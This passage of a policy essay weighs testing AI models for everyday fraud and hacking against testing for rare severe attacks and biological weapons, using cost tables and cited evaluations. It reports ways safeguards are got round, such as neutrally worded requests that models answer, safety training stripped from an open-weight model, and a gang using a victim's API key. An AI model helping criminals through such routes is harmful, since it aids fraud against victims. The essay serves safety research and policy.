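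These results favour testing ordinary crime first, but they are weak evidence. For eight of the nine attacks, only a language model playing five different experts estimated the effect of AI. For the ninth, ransomware against smaller companies, human experts also estimated it and expected a much larger increase than the language model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

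Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about priorities from their study of criminal forums. They advise against panic and recommend that developers keep strengthening safeguards. They consider AI-assisted harassment, especially of women, more urgent than traditional cybercrime. They also think governments may achieve more by regulating online platforms and dealing with job losses than by changing the models.

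Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory experiments are a poor guide to what criminals adopt. This part of their work is awkward for supporters of cost-based testing, because a cost-based test is also a laboratory experiment.

### Past misuse and future models

The main objection to testing for ordinary crime first is that tests are meant to catch harms before they occur. If a developer waited to test whether AI can build zero-day exploits until criminals were routinely using it to do so, people would already have been harmed.

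Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this objection in their paper. An ability that seems impractical today may become useful when technology or circumstances change, so broad testing works as an early warning. They reply that researchers cannot test everything and need some way to choose. That is true, but the choice should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer that underestimates how useful its model is to scammers can tighten its monitoring after a few bad months, but it may not get a second chance if it misjudges the risk of an attack on a country's hospitals.

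Past misuse also reflects what past models could do. None of the hacking cases that Anthropic reported involved its most capable models. Little more than a year after Carlini and colleagues expressed doubts about models' ability to find unknown flaws, a group became the first known to have found several with Claude.

Existing safeguards make the record of misuse harder to interpret. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models the same hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. Judged only by what users got from it, Sol would look like a weak hacker. If developers' tests led to safeguards like these, the rarity of severe misuse is partly a result of testing, so it isn't a reason to test less.

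### Many small losses and one large one

A rare attack can matter more than many frauds. Suppose that a new model makes fraud cheaper, and 20,000 more people a year lose $10,000 each as a result. Suppose the model also raises the yearly chance of an attack that shuts down a country's payment systems and causes $50 billion of damage, from 0.1% to 1%. These numbers are all assumptions.

| | Calculation | Expected extra loss per year |
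|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20,000 × $10,000 | $200 million |
| Severe attack, chance rises to 1% | 0.9% × $50 billion | $450 million |
| Severe attack, chance rises to 0.3% | 0.2% × $50 billion | $100 million |

Fraud is the bigger problem if the chance of the severe attack rises to 0.3%, but the severe attack is the bigger problem if it rises to 1%. Even at 1%, crime statistics would show only the fraud in almost every year.

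Experience so far can hardly distinguish a 0.3% yearly chance of a severe attack from a 1% chance. ChatGPT has been available for four years. With a constant yearly chance of 0.3%, the probability of four years without a severe attack is 99%. It is 96% if the yearly chance is 1%, and about two in three even if the yearly chance is 10%. Observed misuse is good evidence about common crimes but very weak evidence about whether a rare one has become three times as likely.

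Expert estimates do not settle the matter either. In the quantitative study, estimates of total losses varied more widely as the assumed ability of the AI increased, and the human experts gave more weight to extreme losses. The estimates are therefore most uncertain for the models that developers are about to release.

A sceptic could fairly object that this reasoning can justify any test, because someone can always imagine a larger disaster. A developer should therefore have to describe how the attack would happen and which difficult step the model would make easier, and should drop any scenario that nobody can describe in this way.

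The choice also depends on how much of each loss testing could prevent. Suppose safeguards added after testing would prevent half of the extra risk of a severe attack but only 5% of the extra fraud, because scammers can easily switch to another model. Testing for the severe attack would then save $225 million a year in the first case and $50 million in the second, while testing for fraud would save $10 million. In the second case, testing for the severe attack saves more even though fraud causes the larger extra loss. That ranking would reverse if safeguards could prevent more than a quarter of the extra fraud.

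### Biological weapons

The argument from observed harm is weakest for biological weapons. A theft has to pay for itself, but someone who wants to spread a disease needs no profit or money mule, and one success could be enough. The cost per victim and the number of victims the attacker can handle at once therefore hardly matter.

Anthropic disrupted activity in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, so the danger is not purely hypothetical. But a handful of cases cannot show how likely a successful attack is, and testers would have to wait for an attack to get better evidence.

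Testing whether beginners succeed is one part of the cost-based approach that does carry over. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a trial that Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley published in March 2026. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The tasks tested knowledge, and someone who knows the right answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. Developers still need this kind of result before anyone is harmed, but ordering tests by observed harm would put this one close to last.

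The case for testing ordinary crime first is therefore an argument about crime for profit. It may justify changing how developers test for hacking and fraud, but it does not justify delaying tests for biological weapons.

### What a cost-based test would measure

Much of a cost-based test already exists for hacking. Kassianik and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag exercises, and ran each model three times on every exercise. They stopped a run when it reached a spending limit and counted it as a failure. The table shows some of the results. DeepSeek v4 Flash is a cheap open-weight model.

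| Model | Limit per run | Exercises solved | Cost per solved exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 |

The costs in the table cover all three runs, so a single success cost less than the amount listed. On these exercises, criminals who lost access to GPT-5.5 could switch to DeepSeek and lose fairly little.

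The two DeepSeek rows show why a spending limit is informative. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added about $18 to the total bill and solved about four more exercises, at roughly $4.60 each. A gang with thousands of possible victims would do better to stop at $0.80 and move on to the next one, while a spy who needs to get into one ministry would pay the extra. A test that reports only the highest score describes the spy's situation better than the gang's.

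The experiment is a limited measure of uplift because it leaves out the cost of servers and of a person's time, and has no comparison with people who use ordinary hacking tools. The exercises are also public, so models may have seen solutions during training.

A fuller test would give the same task to beginners and professionals. Some would use free or rented tools, some a cheap open-weight model and some the new model. Testers would record the time each person spent, the computing bill and every failed attempt. In the invented example below, a person's time costs $20 an hour.

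| | Free tools, no AI | Cheap open-weight model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's time per attempt | 3 hours | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Computing cost per attempt | $0 | $1 | $4 |
| Success rate | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Cost per success | $200 | $55 | $45 |
| Successes in a 40-hour week | 4 | 16 | 32 |

A test of success rates alone would rank the new model below the free tools. Per success, the new model costs much less than working without AI, but only slightly less than a model that anyone can already download. Its main advantage is that one person can do twice as much in a week. Even that would be of little use to a gang that can receive only ten payments a week, because the downloadable model already brings in 16. Testers therefore have to know what limits a criminal operation before they can say whether a result matters.

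For fraud, the nearest equivalent is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of 12 requests covering romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. They sent these to 14 models and graded the answers from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that could do the job almost by itself. Only 5.6% of the answers reached level 4, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately.

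Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively little help. But they measured how useful each answer was, whereas the workers in the scam compounds used AI mainly to write and translate more messages. A scammer gains little from a single translated message but may gain much more from handling 40 conversations instead of ten. The test also covered only text, used models from 2025 and earlier, and relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would have found.

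Testers could measure scale by recruiting volunteers to play scam workers and giving them simulated victims. They would count how many conversations each volunteer could keep going, in how many languages, and how often the victims became suspicious. They would then repeat the test with last year's model and with no model. The most useful result might be the price of an hour of automated conversation, because testers could then estimate when it would become cheaper than an hour of forced labour in the compounds.

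Some developers already have thresholds that refer to cost, listed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Magic, which develops AI for programming, would treat a model as critical if, among other things, it made finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Meta's 2025 framework referred to running a whole scam for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market.

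Magic's numerical threshold is easier to check, but it needs a fixed starting point. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, three releases that each cut the cost of an attack to a third would make it 27 times cheaper without any of them reaching the threshold. Under Meta's comparison, a new model will look less dangerous if criminals' use of older, cheap models has already lowered black-market prices.

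Jackson and colleagues think most current thresholds have too little connection to evidence. They propose a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that testers update as they learn more. In a network for phishing, a fall in the cost of writing emails would raise the estimated number of attacks, but estimated losses would rise only as far as later steps, such as receiving the money, allowed. This would make a cost test more useful, because the developer would have to state its assumptions about those later steps.

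### What a test result can change

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can delay the release, add safeguards, limit the model to vetted customers or warn those who would have to defend against it. These measures work best when the dangerous requests are unusual. Few people need a working exploit for an unknown firewall flaw, so a developer can restrict such help without annoying most of its customers. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

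Scammers mostly ask for things that many honest people also want, such as a translation, a friendlier reply or a better dating profile. Technical requests can look equally harmless. The models that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested complied with between 8% and 34% of the openly criminal requests in an existing collection, but answered at least 90% of the neutrally worded questions the researchers wrote themselves. They concluded that refusals cannot prevent this kind of misuse, because a system administrator might ask the same questions. Mai and colleagues also found that models helped more when requests looked harmless.

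Model size made little difference in Mai and colleagues' results. The model that gave the most usable help was a small open-weight one with its safety training removed. A stricter threshold for releasing new models would not affect it, because people can already download it.

Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually and stop openly harmful ones as they arrive. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block requests for ransomware or large-scale data theft. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to continue legitimate work that would otherwise look suspicious.

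Checking customers' identities helps most against people who use their own accounts, and much less against a gang like the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used a victim's key and so looked like a paying customer.

Payment controls work whichever AI model the criminal used, including an open-weight model run at home. The bank that saved the retired doctor's money did not need to know how the scammer had written to him. If money mules are the bottleneck in online fraud, better checks on the accounts that receive stolen money would make all such fraud more expensive, with or without AI. These controls are weaker when victims pay in cryptocurrency.

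Other defences outside the AI companies can also have large effects. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023, then a sudden drop. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which gave away web addresses. The drop came just as language models were becoming widely available, which suggests that a lack of free addresses limited phishers more than a lack of well-written emails. Criminals adapt to such measures, as the fraudsters with phone farms did, but adapting costs them money.

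For ordinary fraud, payment controls are therefore probably the most valuable of these measures, followed by monitoring and then, some way behind, release tests. For biological weapons and the most severe hacking, the order is reversed, because a single successful attack may do severe harm that banks can't reverse. This ranking rests mostly on economic reasoning and a few incidents. An experiment comparing the three measures on the same kind of fraud would provide better evidence.

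Tests for fraud could be useful even if they never stopped a release. If a developer learned that its new model could run hundreds of convincing conversations at once, it could warn banks, dating sites and police before releasing it, and tell its own investigators what to look for.

### Findings that would move the effort

For hacking, developers can run both kinds of test at once. Kassianik and colleagues obtained success rates and costs from the same runs, so any developer that already measures peak capability could record the cost of each attempt at almost no extra expense. The two kinds of test compete mainly for people's time. Trials with beginners take weeks, and the experts who could design a realistic fraud test may also be the ones who know how to test for more serious threats.

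On present evidence, developers should continue to let only tests for severe harm stop a release, publish costs alongside the scores, and focus their work against fraud mostly on monitoring. Several findings would justify more effort on testing cost and scale. One is already appearing, as models such as GPT-6 Astra get full marks on some short hacking exercises. When models get the same full marks, the cost of each success can still show whether one model is more useful to criminals than another.

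A stronger reason would be a trial in which beginners did much better with the new model than with a cheap open-weight one. The developer's safeguards would then make a difference, because criminals could not get the same help elsewhere. If beginners did equally well with both, restricting the new model would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on banks, platforms and faster software updates.

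Police data could also support testing ordinary crime at scale first, if they showed that gangs banned by an AI company carried out far fewer attacks afterwards. If the number of victims hardly changed, better fraud tests would be unlikely to help either.

Other findings would favour more work on peak capability, most clearly that profit-seeking criminals regularly use AI-built exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software. Developers should act before that happens, and measuring the cost of building such exploits with AI could show them when. The gang in the earlier example made $19,000 from one campaign, so it could not have afforded a new exploit that cost $200,000 to develop. If testers found that a model could reliably produce one for $5,000, ordinary gangs could afford it. Testing models' ability to find and exploit unknown flaws would then become urgent, even if nobody had yet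 seen a gang use them this way. For biological weapons, the equivalent warning would be novices using a model to complete practical laboratory steps that they could not complete without it.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of illicit AI services could show whether safeguards are working. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for an AI-made fake nude picture of a real person. Such services should become more expensive if developers make their image generators harder to misuse. A price falling towards zero would mean the safeguards were failing, even if the developers' own tests showed otherwise.
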